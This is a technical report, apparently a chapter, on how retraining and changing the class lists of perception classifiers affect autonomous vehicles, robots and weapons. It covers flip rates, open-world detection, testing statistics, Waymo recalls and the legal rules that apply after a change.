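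Bansal and colleagues also measured how often new mistakes occur when nobody tries to prevent them. Their compatibility score is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the 1,000-case example, the score is 900/920, or 98%. When they retrained six classifiers on 5,000 examples instead of 200, all six improved, but the scores ranged from only 40% to 76%.

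People may not notice when a model is updated. Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023), in *What Lies Beneath?*, asked 252 people to identify faces in American Civil War photographs with one of two face-recognition models, which the software chose at random for each photograph. Participants were right only 48.87% of the time about whether the model had changed since the previous photograph, no better than guessing, although the new model returned about 20 possible matches on average and the old one returned 378.

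The new model found many more of the true matches than the old one, with a recall of 0.76 against 0.54. But the participants' recall rose only from 56% to 63%, and about 81% of the matches they chose were correct with either model. This hidden update helped a little, so such updates don't always harm a team. The participants had little time to form habits around the old model, unlike a driver or drone operator who has used a system for a year.

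Telling people about an update is necessary but may not be enough. Solomon and colleagues warned their participants that an update could make the agent worse, then showed them the old and new agents side by side. When the update had made the agent worse overall, people who watched both agents on the board they had corrected chose the better agent only 42% of the time. People who watched them on a board where the agents' scores differed most chose correctly 73% of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen, so asking operators whether an explanation helped is a poor way to test it.

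A warehouse operator would therefore learn very little from a notice that accuracy has risen from 92% to 94%. The 20 negative flips are more useful. If 15 of them are hand-pushed trolleys that the new version labels "shelf", the operator can learn that from one sentence and a few recordings before the robots start using that version.

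## Adding, splitting and merging classes

Adding, splitting or merging classes changes the set of possible labels, so it can break any component that refers to a class by name, even if the classifier makes no mistakes. Retraining alone can change which label an object gets, but it leaves that set the same.

A company whose delivery vehicles use one class, "bicycle", for anyone with a bicycle might split it into "person riding" and "person pushing a bicycle", because a rider could cross the road at 5 metres a second and someone on foot at 1.4. Uber's class list did not make this distinction when its car hit a woman pushing a bicycle in Tempe.

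### What the split changes

A classifier's scores add up to 1, so when "bicycle" is split into "person riding" and "person pushing a bicycle", the two new classes have to share its score. Suppose an object scored 0.54 for "bicycle" and 0.40 for "pedestrian". After the split, it might score 0.30 for "person riding", 0.24 for "person pushing a bicycle" and 0.40 for "pedestrian". The label changes to "pedestrian", although the evidence for a bicycle is as strong as before. A rule that requires a score of 0.5 also stops applying to the object, because neither new class reaches that threshold.

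Splitting a class also makes accuracy figures from before and after the change incomparable. Suppose the old version labelled 920 of 1,000 test objects correctly. If the new version does equally well on the old classes but confuses riding a bicycle with pushing one 15 times, accuracy falls from 92% to 90.5%. Converting both new labels back to "bicycle" restores the 92%. The flip rate can also rise, because switches between riding and pushing did not change the label under the old list.

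| Part of the system | Work the split requires |
|---|---|
| Training images | Label riding and pushing separately, and look for people with bicycles among the old "pedestrian" images |
| Test recordings | Relabel every bicycle and mark when riders get off |
| Thresholds and calibration | Set and check them again for each new class |
| Old accuracy and flip rates | Compare them only after converting new labels to old ones |
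| Tracker | Allow matches between the new classes and with "pedestrian", so that getting off doesn't start a new track |
| Path prediction | Give each class its own speeds and goals |
| Right-of-way and clearance rules | Replace every test for "bicycle" |
| Displays, alarms and logs | Add the new names and keep old records searchable |

The most dangerous part of splitting the "bicycle" class is the rules keyed to it, because they fail silently. A rule that leaves 1.5 metres when passing a bicycle stops applying after the split, without raising an error. Software that stores classes as numbers has a similar weakness. If someone inserts a class in the middle of the list, a component that still uses the old numbering will misread every class after it.

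A parked bicycle with nobody near it fits neither new class, so the company needs a third class for whatever remains of the old one. It also has to decide how to label a rider who waits at a red light with one foot on the ground. Unless the definitions settle such cases, annotators will label them differently, and the model will learn an inconsistent boundary.

### Relabelling old images or labelling new ones

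Suppose the company has 10,000 images labelled "bicycle" and can afford to label 10,000 images with the finer classes. It can relabel the old images or label new ones. Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2022) compared these options in *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies*, assuming that each image costs the same to label either way. In their largest test, a model first learned 123 broad groups of living things from 50,000 photographs and then had to learn 810 species.

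| Data for learning the species | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Old photographs, relabelled by species | 71.26% |
| New photographs, labelled by species | 73.64% |
| New photographs, plus the old ones with their broad labels | 82.98% |
| The same, plus the links between groups and species and the model's own guesses at the species | 84.34% |
| Both sets labelled by species, at twice the cost | 84.51% |

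Labelling new photographs worked better mainly because the old ones were still useful with their old labels. Starting from the old model also helped, since training from scratch on the new photographs gave only 65.69%.

The links let training add the scores of related classes. For an old image labelled "bicycle", the scores for riding and pushing a bicycle should add up to 1, even though the label doesn't specify which the person is doing. If the model gives 0.5 to riding, 0.3 to pushing and 0.2 to "pedestrian", training treats the "bicycle" score as 0.8 and moves the remaining 0.2 towards the bicycle classes. Training can also use the old label to filter the model's guesses, ignoring a guess of "pedestrian" for this image.

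Screening assumes that each new class comes from a single old one, but real class lists don't always fit this assumption. Lin and colleagues found that annotators of Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street images, had merged some old classes as well as splitting others. On that dataset, the links alone brought no benefit over training on both sets of labels. If the company's old annotators sometimes labelled people pushing bicycles as "pedestrian", screening would discard correct guesses.

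For the company, labelling new training images looks like the better choice. It still has to relabel its old test recordings, because it can't use a test label of "bicycle" to check whether the model distinguishes the new classes. Pushing is also rare, and if 3% of people with bicycles are pushing them, 10,000 new images will contain only about 300 examples. The old images probably contain another 300, and a first version of the new model could find likely examples for people to relabel.

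### When the old images are gone

These results depend on keeping all the old data. In *CLEO*, Muralidhara, Bukhari and colleagues (2024) criticise that requirement and study a model that must learn finer classes without any earlier images. In one test, the model started with seven broad classes of street scenery and split them into 19 over several steps. The test measured how well the predicted areas overlapped the true ones.

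| Method | Class that never split (sky) | Classes split off | What remained of the old classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on everything at once | 90.3% | 61.2% | 48.0% |
| PLOP, an earlier method | 87.6% | 34.4% | 13.0% |
| MoOn, the method in *CLEO* | 90.2% | 39.5% | 37.0% |

MoOn also adds the new classes' scores to their parent class's score before comparing the new model with the old one, so the new model isn't penalised for predicting "person riding" where the old one predicted "bicycle".

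The averages hide a complete failure on one class. The last step added "motorcycle", which is rare in the images. Training on everything at once scored 41% on this class, but every method that worked without the old images scored 0%. The same could happen with "person pushing a bicycle", so the company needs a separate score for each new class.

Performance falls further when classes are changed repeatedly. On Mapillary Vistas, MoOn's overall score was 21.4% when it learned all the new classes in one step and 6.5% when it learned them in ten. *Continual Visual Learning under Evolving Semantic Concept Shift* (2026) reports a much smaller decline, from 90.6% to 86.5% over five revisions, with accuracy on unchanged concepts still above 92%. Both results favour a few large revisions over many small ones.

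Adding a completely new class can teach the model to miss old ones. If annotators mark only scooter riders in the new images, training treats the unmarked pedestrians as background. *Knowing the Unknown* (2026) describes this confusion and has the old model label the old classes in the new images. Storing old examples isn't enough, because the model still learns the mistake from the new images.

Merging is easier, because the system can do it after classification. Muralidhara and colleagues point out that combining the predictions for several classes avoids further forgetting. If the company later wants "bicycle" back, it can add together the scores for the new classes. The rules can give a merged class only one passing distance, and the larger of the two old distances is safer.

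### Objects that fit no class

However long the list is, some objects won't fit it, and the system needs a way to recognise them.

The simplest method is a score threshold, such as labelling an object "unknown" when no class scores above 0.6. This often fails because each class's score is relative to the scores of the other classes. A classifier with two classes might produce raw outputs of 10 and 5 for a clear photograph of a rider, and 1 and −4 for a strange object. The difference is 5 in both cases, so both objects get a top score of 0.993.

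An energy score keeps the information that the conversion to probabilities discards:

energy = −ln(sum of e^(raw output) over all classes)

The rider's energy is about −10 and the strange object's is about −1. Higher energy suggests an unknown object.

Another method measures distance from known examples. The network turns each object into a list of numbers, and the system stores the average list for each class. If 99% of known riders lie within a certain distance of their average, the system can use that distance as the limit for riders. It labels anything outside every class's limit "unknown". About 1% of genuine riders will then fall outside the limit for riders. The system may still label an adult tricycle a bicycle because the two look so similar.

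*Beyond Benchmarks* tested Edge-TSR, whose classifier has 41 sign classes, in places with signs outside those classes and familiar signs in unusual shapes or materials. Label accuracy fell from 75% on the busy city drive to 37%, and precision fell from 75% to 24%. The detection score fell much less, from 73% to 59%. *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes most of the failure to the classifier, which gave unfamiliar signs wrong labels with high confidence. The test mixed signs from missing classes with oddly made signs, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

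Edge-TSR's lock, which ignores "unknown" readings, can then keep those wrong labels in place. The study suggests energy scores or distances as a remedy but didn't test them.

### Training a detector to report unknown objects

Open-world detection trains a detector to find unknown objects and later learn them as new classes. The founding method is ORE, from *Towards Open World Object Detection* (2021). It works as follows:

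1. Train on the known classes. One part of the network proposes image regions that probably contain an object of some kind.
2. Automatically label promising regions "unknown" if they match no annotated object.
3. Train the network to place objects of the same class close together in its internal representation and different classes far apart, with "unknown" as one of the classes.
4. Calculate an energy score for each detection and use it to separate known objects from unknown ones.
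5. Have people label the unknown objects that deserve a class, then teach the detector those classes without retraining it from scratch.

Step 4 requires a validation set in which people have already labelled unknown objects, so that ORE can learn what energies to expect. *Expanding Low-Density Latent Regions for Open-Set Object Detection* (2022) found that ORE also trained on this set. Without that training, its detection score on known classes fell from 58.45 to 53.96, and it labelled many known objects "unknown".

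Most later methods need labels only for known classes, but they still miss most unknown objects. To find out what happens to these objects, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *NEST*, trained a detector on 20 classes and examined how it processed 15,704 objects of other classes. Without an "unknown" output, the detector located 67% of the objects and gave them all known labels. It labelled trucks "car" in 66% of cases.

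Adding a "not known" output fixed most of the labels, but the detector then reported only 0.5% of the unknown objects. It keeps 100 detections per image, and most of these were patches of empty background, which scored higher for "not known" than real objects did. NEST ranks detections by how well each box seems to fit an object of any kind, which raised the share of unknown objects reported to 43.5%.

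The table gives the share of unknown objects that four detectors found on the same benchmark. Each stage adds more known classes.

| Detector | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OW-DETR (2022) | 7.5% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| PROB (2023) | 19.4% | 17.4% | 19.6% |
| OrthogonalDet (2024) | 24.6% | 26.3% | 29.1% |
| NEST (2026) | 43.5% | 31.0% | 36.4% |

Part of NEST's lead comes from using more of its 100 detections on unknown objects. When all methods had the same number of unknown detections, NEST still found 1.2 to 1.6 times as many unknown objects as the other methods. These figures don't count false alarms, which matter a great deal for a car that brakes for anything unknown. Even NEST misses more than half of the unknown objects, so a vehicle still needs a collision check that doesn't depend on an object's class.

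NEST also assigns each unknown object to a broader group, such as "animal" or "vehicle". In a test where every unknown object belonged to a group NEST had learned, it chose the right group for 49.5% of the unknown objects it detected, which was 27% of all unknown objects in the test. This is accurate enough for a planner to add caution around a possible animal, but not to reduce caution around possible furniture.

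### When the class list is a set of words

Open-vocabulary models, such as the one in the drone study, take their class names as text. The model converts each name and each image region into a list of numbers, then labels each region with the name that matches it best. The company could split "bicycle" by typing two new phrases, without collecting any images. But anyone who can edit the text can also change the class list, and even small edits can have large effects.

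Suppose a region scores 0.31 for "pedestrian" and 0.33 for "person pushing a bicycle". If someone adds the overlapping term "cyclist" and it scores 0.34, the label changes from "person pushing a bicycle" to "cyclist", even though the image and the other two scores are the same. Some models also use the text when analyzing the image, so adding a word can change the other scores.

The simplest test is to replace a class name with a synonym. In *LexiDet-OVD*, Thakur and Singhal (2026) gave four detectors different wordings with the same meaning, such as "bicycle", "bike" and "bicycles". The table shows the average gap in detection score, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the best and worst wording for 30 classes.

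| Detector | COCO photographs | LVIS photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 23.4 | 29.9 |
| OWL-ViT | 19.8 | 12.2 |
| YOLO-World | 6.6 | 13.0 |
| OWLv2 | 5.3 | 5.1 |

In one photograph, OWL-ViT drew the same box around a person for "person" and "human", but scored it 0.199 for "person" and 0.087 for "human". A threshold of 0.10 would remove the person from the output if the class list contained "human" instead of "person". The five COCO classes with the largest gaps for Grounding DINO, at 37 to 49 points, included "person", "car" and "traffic light", which are all common on roads.

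Combining several wordings helps some models and harms others. One method raised Grounding DINO's LVIS score from 51.6 to 56.6 but lowered OWLv2's from 71.6 to 69.2, and it must run the detector once for each wording. *Prompt Sensitivity in Vision-Language Grounding* (2026) found that combining wordings in a different system reduced variation without improving accuracy. Choosing a model that is less sensitive to wording seems a better first step.

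Leaving class names out of the list can also cause errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Omission*, shortened a list of 80 classes to eight and scored only those eight. The large version of Grounding DINO lost 16.2 points. In one image, with "vase" missing from the list, it labeled a vase as a bowl. Across the test, it gave a listed label to about 52% of the objects whose classes were not on the list.

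Some detectors score lower when they are given a shorter list of classes. One remedy uses a second model to suggest names for what is in the image. The detector uses these names to interpret the scene but can report only the requested classes. This recovered 79% of the lost score. The method leaves out names closely related to a requested class, because they can lower the score of a real example of that class. Detectors that analyse the image independently of the text lost little from the shorter list.

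A class can stop working without warning. In *Text Alone Predicts Which Classes a Segmentation Readout Keeps*, Yan (2026) trained a pixel-labelling model on 171 named classes, then gave it 150 class names from another dataset. The overlap score was below 1% for 51 of them, compared with 12 before the training. With a different base model, the average score rose from 15.0% to 20.8%, but the number of failed classes also rose, from 12 to 39.

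Training had raised the scores of names similar to those in the training list, so the model assigned them pixels that belonged to classes with less similar names. The similarity between a new name and its nearest training name therefore predicts which classes are at risk. When Yan moved a matching name in or out of the training list without changing the images, the effect of training on that class changed by 21 points. The company can measure this similarity for "person pushing a bicycle" before it processes any images, then test the phrase on real recordings if the similarity is low.

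### Changing the list safely

The company can limit most of these risks by making the change in a fixed order:

1. Write a definition of each class, with pictures of the difficult cases, and give the list a version number. Give each class a permanent identifier and never reuse it. For an open-vocabulary model, the version should include the exact wording, any context words and the thresholds.
2. Write down how the old and new classes correspond. Software can convert "person riding" to "bicycle" automatically, but converting in the other direction requires another look at the image.
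3. Choose a broad parent class for the decisions that matter most to safety.
4. Update every component that reads labels so that it accepts both lists. If it receives a class it doesn't recognise, it should use the parent class and report an error.
5. Run both lists side by side, with only the old one controlling the vehicle.
6. Switch while the vehicle is parked, so that no track carries an old label into the new list, and keep the old version ready to restore.

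Changing a dataset's classes without publishing an official mapping from the old ones to the new creates work for others. Mapillary Vistas went from 66 classes to 124 without one, so Muralidhara and colleagues had to reconstruct the mapping by comparing the old and new labels on the same images.

The parent class gives the planner a stable score when the finer classes are uncertain. In the earlier example, the scores were 0.30 for riding, 0.24 for pushing and 0.40 for "pedestrian". If all three have the parent "person", its score is their sum, 0.94, which doesn't change when one of the three rises at the expense of another. The car can slow down and leave room based on "person", and use the finer classes only to forecast the person's speed and path. The parent's rules should be at least as cautious as those of any class within it, so they should include the 1.5-metre passing distance for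 bicycles.

During the side-by-side run, the company converts the new labels to old ones and looks for disagreements. Of 1,000 objects labeled "bicycle" under the old list, 930 might be labeled "person riding" under the new one, 40 "person pushing a bicycle" and 30 "pedestrian". The first two groups match the old label. Reviewers should check all 30 pedestrians, since some may be people whose bicycles the new version failed to detect.

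The company should also check the 40 people pushing bicycles and a sample of the riders, because converting both classes to "bicycle" hides any confusion between them. If 4% of bicycles are being pushed, it needs about 2,500 bicycles to collect 100 examples of pushing. It could collect them sooner by recording outside railway stations or on steep hills, but it should leave those recordings out when it estimates how often each error occurs in ordinary traffic.

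## Testing and approving a system whose classes can change

A retrained model, a new class list and a new voting rule can each pass their own tests and still make a vehicle or weapon act badly together. The last tests therefore have to cover the whole system, from sensor data to action. The order below starts with the tests that endanger nobody:

1. Replay recorded tracks through the old and new versions.
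2. Inject label changes on purpose and check the resulting action.
3. Send the system late and conflicting information.
4. Run the new version in working vehicles without giving it control.
5. Release it in stages.
6. Keep logs from which an investigator can reconstruct every label change. The logs have to work from the first test onwards.

### Replaying recordings

The tester runs the same recordings through both versions and compares the labels, then the planned actions. The negative flip rate and the flip rate summarise the differences in labels. Running the old version twice beforehand gives a baseline. If two runs of identical software disagree on 0.2% of labels because of small timing differences, a 0.3% disagreement between versions is only weak evidence of the update's effect.

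The replay should run on the vehicle's own computer, with data fed in at the original speed. A faster office machine might process every frame, including those the vehicle's computer would skip on a busy street.

A recorded drive doesn't change in response to the actions of a new version of the system. Suppose the old version drove on where the new one would have braked. From that moment, the recording shows the road from a place the car would not have reached, and it can't show how the driver behind would have responded to the brake lights. To test what happens after that point, the tester needs a simulator or a test track.

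### Injecting label changes

Recordings contain few dangerous label changes, so the tester has to create them. With six classes, there are 30 possible changes from one class to another. Trying each at five distances and for three durations takes 450 runs per scene, which is practical in a simulator.

A test should pass or fail the system on what the vehicle does. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a person standing 60 metres ahead, and its designers want it never to need more than 4 m/s² of braking. Ignoring reaction time, it needs 3.3 m/s² if it brakes at once. If a wrong label delays braking by one second, 40 metres remain and the car needs 5 m/s², so it fails. Stopping at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the car can tolerate a wrong label for half a second. If the person is 80 metres away, it can tolerate one for 1.5 seconds. Engineers can use these times as limits when they set the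 length of a vote or the strength of a lock.

| Injected fault | Example | The system passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Brief wrong label | "Pedestrian" becomes "other" for half a second | The car keeps slowing down |
| Alternating labels | "Vehicle" and "other" swap every 0.3 seconds | The forecast keeps the object's speed and direction |
| Stale label | A rider gets off, but the label stays "cyclist" for three seconds | The car still leaves enough room for someone on foot |
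| Lost track | The track of a person beside a stopped car ends | The car stays stopped until it has checked the space |
| Unfamiliar class | The planner receives a class that isn't on its list | It uses the parent class and reports an error |
| Lost protection | "Ambulance" becomes "military vehicle" for one reading | The weapon holds fire |

Of these tests, only the stale-label one would expose a system that holds on to every label.

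### Late and conflicting information

Messages from sources other than the system's sensors need their own tests. The tester sends messages whose content is correct, but sends them late, twice, out of order and with the wrong timestamps.

Suppose a drone receives two records about a lorry. One, observed on Monday, lists it as military, and the other, observed on Wednesday, lists it as belonging to a hospital. The final label should be "protected" whichever record arrives first. Testers can try every order of arrival for a small set of messages, since five messages have only 120 possible orders. If the final label depends on the order, the system is probably using the time of arrival instead of the time of observation.

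The tester should also find out how late a correction can arrive and still work. For a weapon, that means withdrawing a target's approval ten seconds before release, then five, then one, until the withdrawal no longer stops the strike. Operators need to know that time limit. For a car, the tester can delay a remote operator's answer until it is out of date and check that the car requests a new one. The tester can also cut the connection after a correction has reached three of five databases, to see whether any component acts on the old label in the other two.

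### Running the new version without control

In a shadow run, the new version receives live data in a working vehicle while the old version drives. This tests the new version on streets and in weather that are missing from the recordings, and the system logs every case in which it would have acted differently from the old one. A shadow run can't show how the new version handles the results of its own driving.

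The length of the run depends on how rare a harmful label change has to be. If such changes occur in a share *p* of tracks, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent tracks is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1/10,000, this chance falls to 5% when:

*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So about 30,000 independent tracks without a harmful change show, with 95% confidence, that such changes occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tracks. A handy shortcut is to divide 3 by the limit. If harmful changes do turn up, the tester needs more tracks to support the same claim:

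| Harmful changes found | Tracks needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |

A system that only just meets the limit will usually fail this test. Even a system with a true rate of 1 in 20,000, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 tracks without a harmful change. At 1 in 100,000, the chance is 74%. A team that repeats the test until it passes will eventually pass by luck, so it has to set the number of tracks and the definition of "harmful" before it starts.

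The tracks also have to be independent, and tracks from the same drive rarely are. Suppose the 30,000 tracks come from 300 drives with 100 tracks each, and errors within a drive have a correlation of 0.05, perhaps because a dirty lens affects every track in that drive. The standard correction divides the number of tracks by 1 + 99 × 0.05, or 5.95. That leaves the equivalent of about 5,000 independent tracks, which supports a limit of only about 1 in 1,700.

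Missed errors weaken the result too. If reviewers notice only 80% of harmful changes, they need 37,500 tracks instead of 30,000.

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a car that tracks 1,000 objects an hour would average one failure every ten hours. That might be acceptable for needless slowing but not for failing to stop for a person. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million tracks without a failure. Rare objects are even harder to test. If one track in 5,000 is a wheelchair user, 30,000 tracks contain about six of them, and six successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 39%. For rare and serious cases, testers need staged scenes and injected faults as well as ordinary driving.

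### Releasing in stages and keeping logs

The operator next installs the new version in a few vehicles, then in more. The length of each stage can be calculated in the same way. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 hours, the operator needs about 3,000 hours of driving, or 30 days with ten cars driving ten hours a day. Each stage also has to include the right situations, since the operator will learn almost nothing about school buses from a month in the school holidays. The operator should decide beforehand which events will require switching the whole fleet back to the old version, and should practise the switch.

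Besides the scores, messages and version numbers mentioned earlier, a log needs the settings of any vote or lock, the time on each component's clock and the action the planner chose. If each of fifty tracks produces ten 200-byte records a second, the log grows by only about 360 megabytes an hour. Camera and lidar data take far more space, so a system might keep them only for a few seconds around each label change. A stale label doesn't trigger a recording because it doesn't change, so the system should also save some random clips.

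The log itself needs testing. Someone who didn't build the system can pick 100 label changes at random and try to reproduce each one from the log alone. If they can't reproduce a change, the log is missing information.

### The Waymo school-bus recall

A recall of Waymo's driverless taxis shows how hard it is to prove that an update has fixed a fault. In October 2025, the US regulator NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

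Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A software release dated 20 August changed how its cars predicted what other road users intended to do. The cars also had older features that kept them from getting in the way of buses. With the new predictions, when a car was stopped or stopping for a school bus, the software could determine that the car was blocking the bus and make it drive on to get out of the way. Waymo attributed the fault to these predictions and priorities and did not mention any change of label. Comparing only labels would therefore probably have missed the fault, but a replay that included the car's resulting action might have caught it.

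| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Date of the software release with the new predictions |
| Mid-September | Waymo installs it widely |
| 22 September | First known case of a car driving on too early |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a correction on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall of 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into 2,895 vehicles |

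Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November 2025, and of no collisions.

Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles of driving in July 2025, before the August software release. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Phil Koopman points out that if such failures are new, safe miles driven with earlier software don't support a claim about the current version. Waymo's filing suggests that the failures were new, since the behaviour appeared only with the August release.

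After 19 incidents, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving at school times. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so. Waymo kept driving at those times, and Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses.

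Austin officials pointed to at least three more incidents after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to The Washington Times (2025). By late January, the district had documented 23 incidents in all, Education Week (2026) reports. These included the January case in which a remote agent gave a car the wrong answer. The November correction stopped cars from prioritizing a clear path for the bus over staying still, so it could work as designed and still not prevent an incident caused by a person's wrong answer.

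In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy was adequate. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA will also look for the causes of these later incidents, and it has not concluded that the fix failed.

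Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes Waymo's reply that it had "made significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. It also notes that NHTSA kept the total number of incidents confidential in its document.

Both statements could be true, and neither shows whether the update worked. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period after the update was much longer. If there were 10 incidents in those two months and 15 in the next seven months of school, 60% would have come after the update even though the monthly rate fell from 5 to about 2. The later incidents do show that the update did not fully fix the problem.

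A lack of citations is also weaker evidence than a lack of incidents. Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras. Schools also close for the summer, so part of the period since March provides no evidence. The most useful figure would be the number of stopped buses the cars encountered. If cameras had recorded 3,000 such encounters without a violation, the failure rate would be below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

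Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Waymo claimed that its updated software did better than human drivers, so the estimate and the claim may cover different periods. Koopman also asks what should make a company stop driving in a situation that its software keeps getting wrong. A sensible rule would keep the cars away from school buses that are loading, or put safety drivers in the cars, until the company had enough clean encounters to support its claim.

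### A fault in recognition

Recognition did play a part in another Waymo recall, which covers 3,871 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that its cars could enter motorway construction zones at speed because they either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them. Waymo restricted motorway driving until it had put what it called operational mitigations in place. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted motorway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and began resuming motorway trips on 25 June.

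*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It took its cars off motorways altogether and recalled all 4,488 of them. The later incidents may have a different cause from the earlier ones. But they began more than three months after motorway trips resumed, so a few weeks without incidents after the release would have given false reassurance.

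### What the law requires after a change

Laws differ on whether anyone has to approve a change before it takes effect. The EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. Changes to a system that keeps learning are exempt if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

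A robot maker could, for example, document that its robots will retrain every month, keep the same class list and reject any version with a negative flip rate above 1% on a fixed test. A monthly update within those limits would not need a new assessment. Adding an unplanned class might need a new assessment if it made the robot less accurate on the old classes. The exception protects people only if the documents set limits that someone can test, rather than just promising that the robot "will continue to improve".

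The Act also requires makers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. This can happen when a robot trains on its own wrong labels. A customer who makes a substantial modification can take on the maker's legal duties, so a warehouse should find out whether retraining counts as one before it retrains its robots.

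In December 2026, these duties did not yet apply to AI built into regulated products. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2028. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes, and it leaves most rules for cars to separate vehicle laws.

Those vehicle laws include UN Regulation No. 156, which the EU and a number of other countries apply. Manufacturers have to assess whether each software update affects anything an authority approved. If an update does, they have to go back to the authority, which can ask for more tests. It can be hard to decide whether retraining a classifier has such an effect, because the code and class list may stay the same while the classifier labels some objects differently.

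Under US federal law, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and NHTSA acts when it finds a defect. In the school-bus case, Waymo installed the corrective update in November 2025, decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it eight days later. States can react faster. Rivers reports that California banned Waymo from its motorways in November 2026, calling the repeated entries into construction zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

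The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires new testing when a weapon system changes after its first operational tests, whether engineers or machine learning caused the change. Regression tests check that the change has not weakened critical safety features. Senior officials must also review a modified weapon again if its algorithms, targets or operating environment differ substantially from those they approved.

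These rules fit a scheduled update well. They are harder to apply to a weapon that adjusts its model every minute, because the directive sets no numerical threshold for the size of change that requires retesting. The directive is also department policy, not a statute, so the department can revise it without a vote in Congress.

### Weapons that learn in the field

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Few of these states are known to carry out such reviews. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons under its own rules.

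A legal review normally examines a weapon whose behaviour stays the same. If a weapon learns in the field, lawyers have to judge what it does today and everything it might learn before the next review. If it also chooses its own targets, they have to judge whether it can tell civilians from soldiers, a task the law usually leaves to the weapon's users. Two weapons of the same type can also learn different things, so approval of one no longer covers the other.

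Some would ban such learning. The International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended since 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. That could easily include a weapon that changes its own definition of a target. The case for a ban is that no test can cover everything the weapon might learn in battle, including from an enemy trying to mislead it. The main objection is that a ban could also rule out useful learning, such as getting better at recognising ambulances in a new country. A fixed model can also fail unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings.

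Others would allow learning within tested limits. For instance, a weapon could learn to recognise more protected objects but never to relax the conditions for an attack. This is hard to guarantee in a single model, because training that raises the score for "ambulance" also changes the scores of other classes.

To enforce the limit, the weapon could keep an unchanged copy of the approved model alongside the one that learns, and strike only if both label the object a military target. Learning could then block strikes but couldn't cause any that the approved model would have ruled out. However, the weapon couldn't learn to attack a new type of target, and faulty learning might still stop it from firing when soldiers need it to. The check would also miss any mistakes that both models share.

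A third group would review the weapon again after each change. Many states that carry out reviews already treat a significantly modified weapon as a new one, and it arguably makes no difference whether a person or the software made the modification. But a review that takes place after the weapon has used what it learned comes too late for anyone the weapon wrongly attacked.

The weapon could instead collect data in the field and start using the new model only after a review. That solves the timing problem, but it turns learning in the field into an ordinary update. Reviewing each weapon's model separately would also take a lot of work. If 200 drones each needed an eight-hour review every week, the military would need 40 full-time reviewers. Combining their data into one new model would require only one review.

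*An Approach for Assessing Autonomous and AI-Enabled Capabilities within Weapons Systems* (Conn, Assaad and Tessier, 2025) proposes assessing each autonomous capability of a weapon throughout its life. Target recognition would have its own database entry listing its known risks, components and tests, and the people responsible at each stage. If recognition changed, reviewers could start from that entry. They would still have to test the rest of the weapon because, as Conn and colleagues warn, an error in one component can cause errors in others.

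The strongest combination of these approaches seems to be requiring a fixed model to confirm every strike, limiting what the learning model can do between reviews, and holding a new review before changing the fixed model. Nobody can check in advance whether a weapon that can't work under those conditions is lawful, so the case for banning such weapons is strong.

### The UN talks at the end of 2026

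States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A draft before the negotiators in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over them, according to ThePrint.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* describes a meeting before the March session at which some participants complained that the text had lost earlier wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. Such wording would be directly relevant to a weapon whose classes can change after approval.

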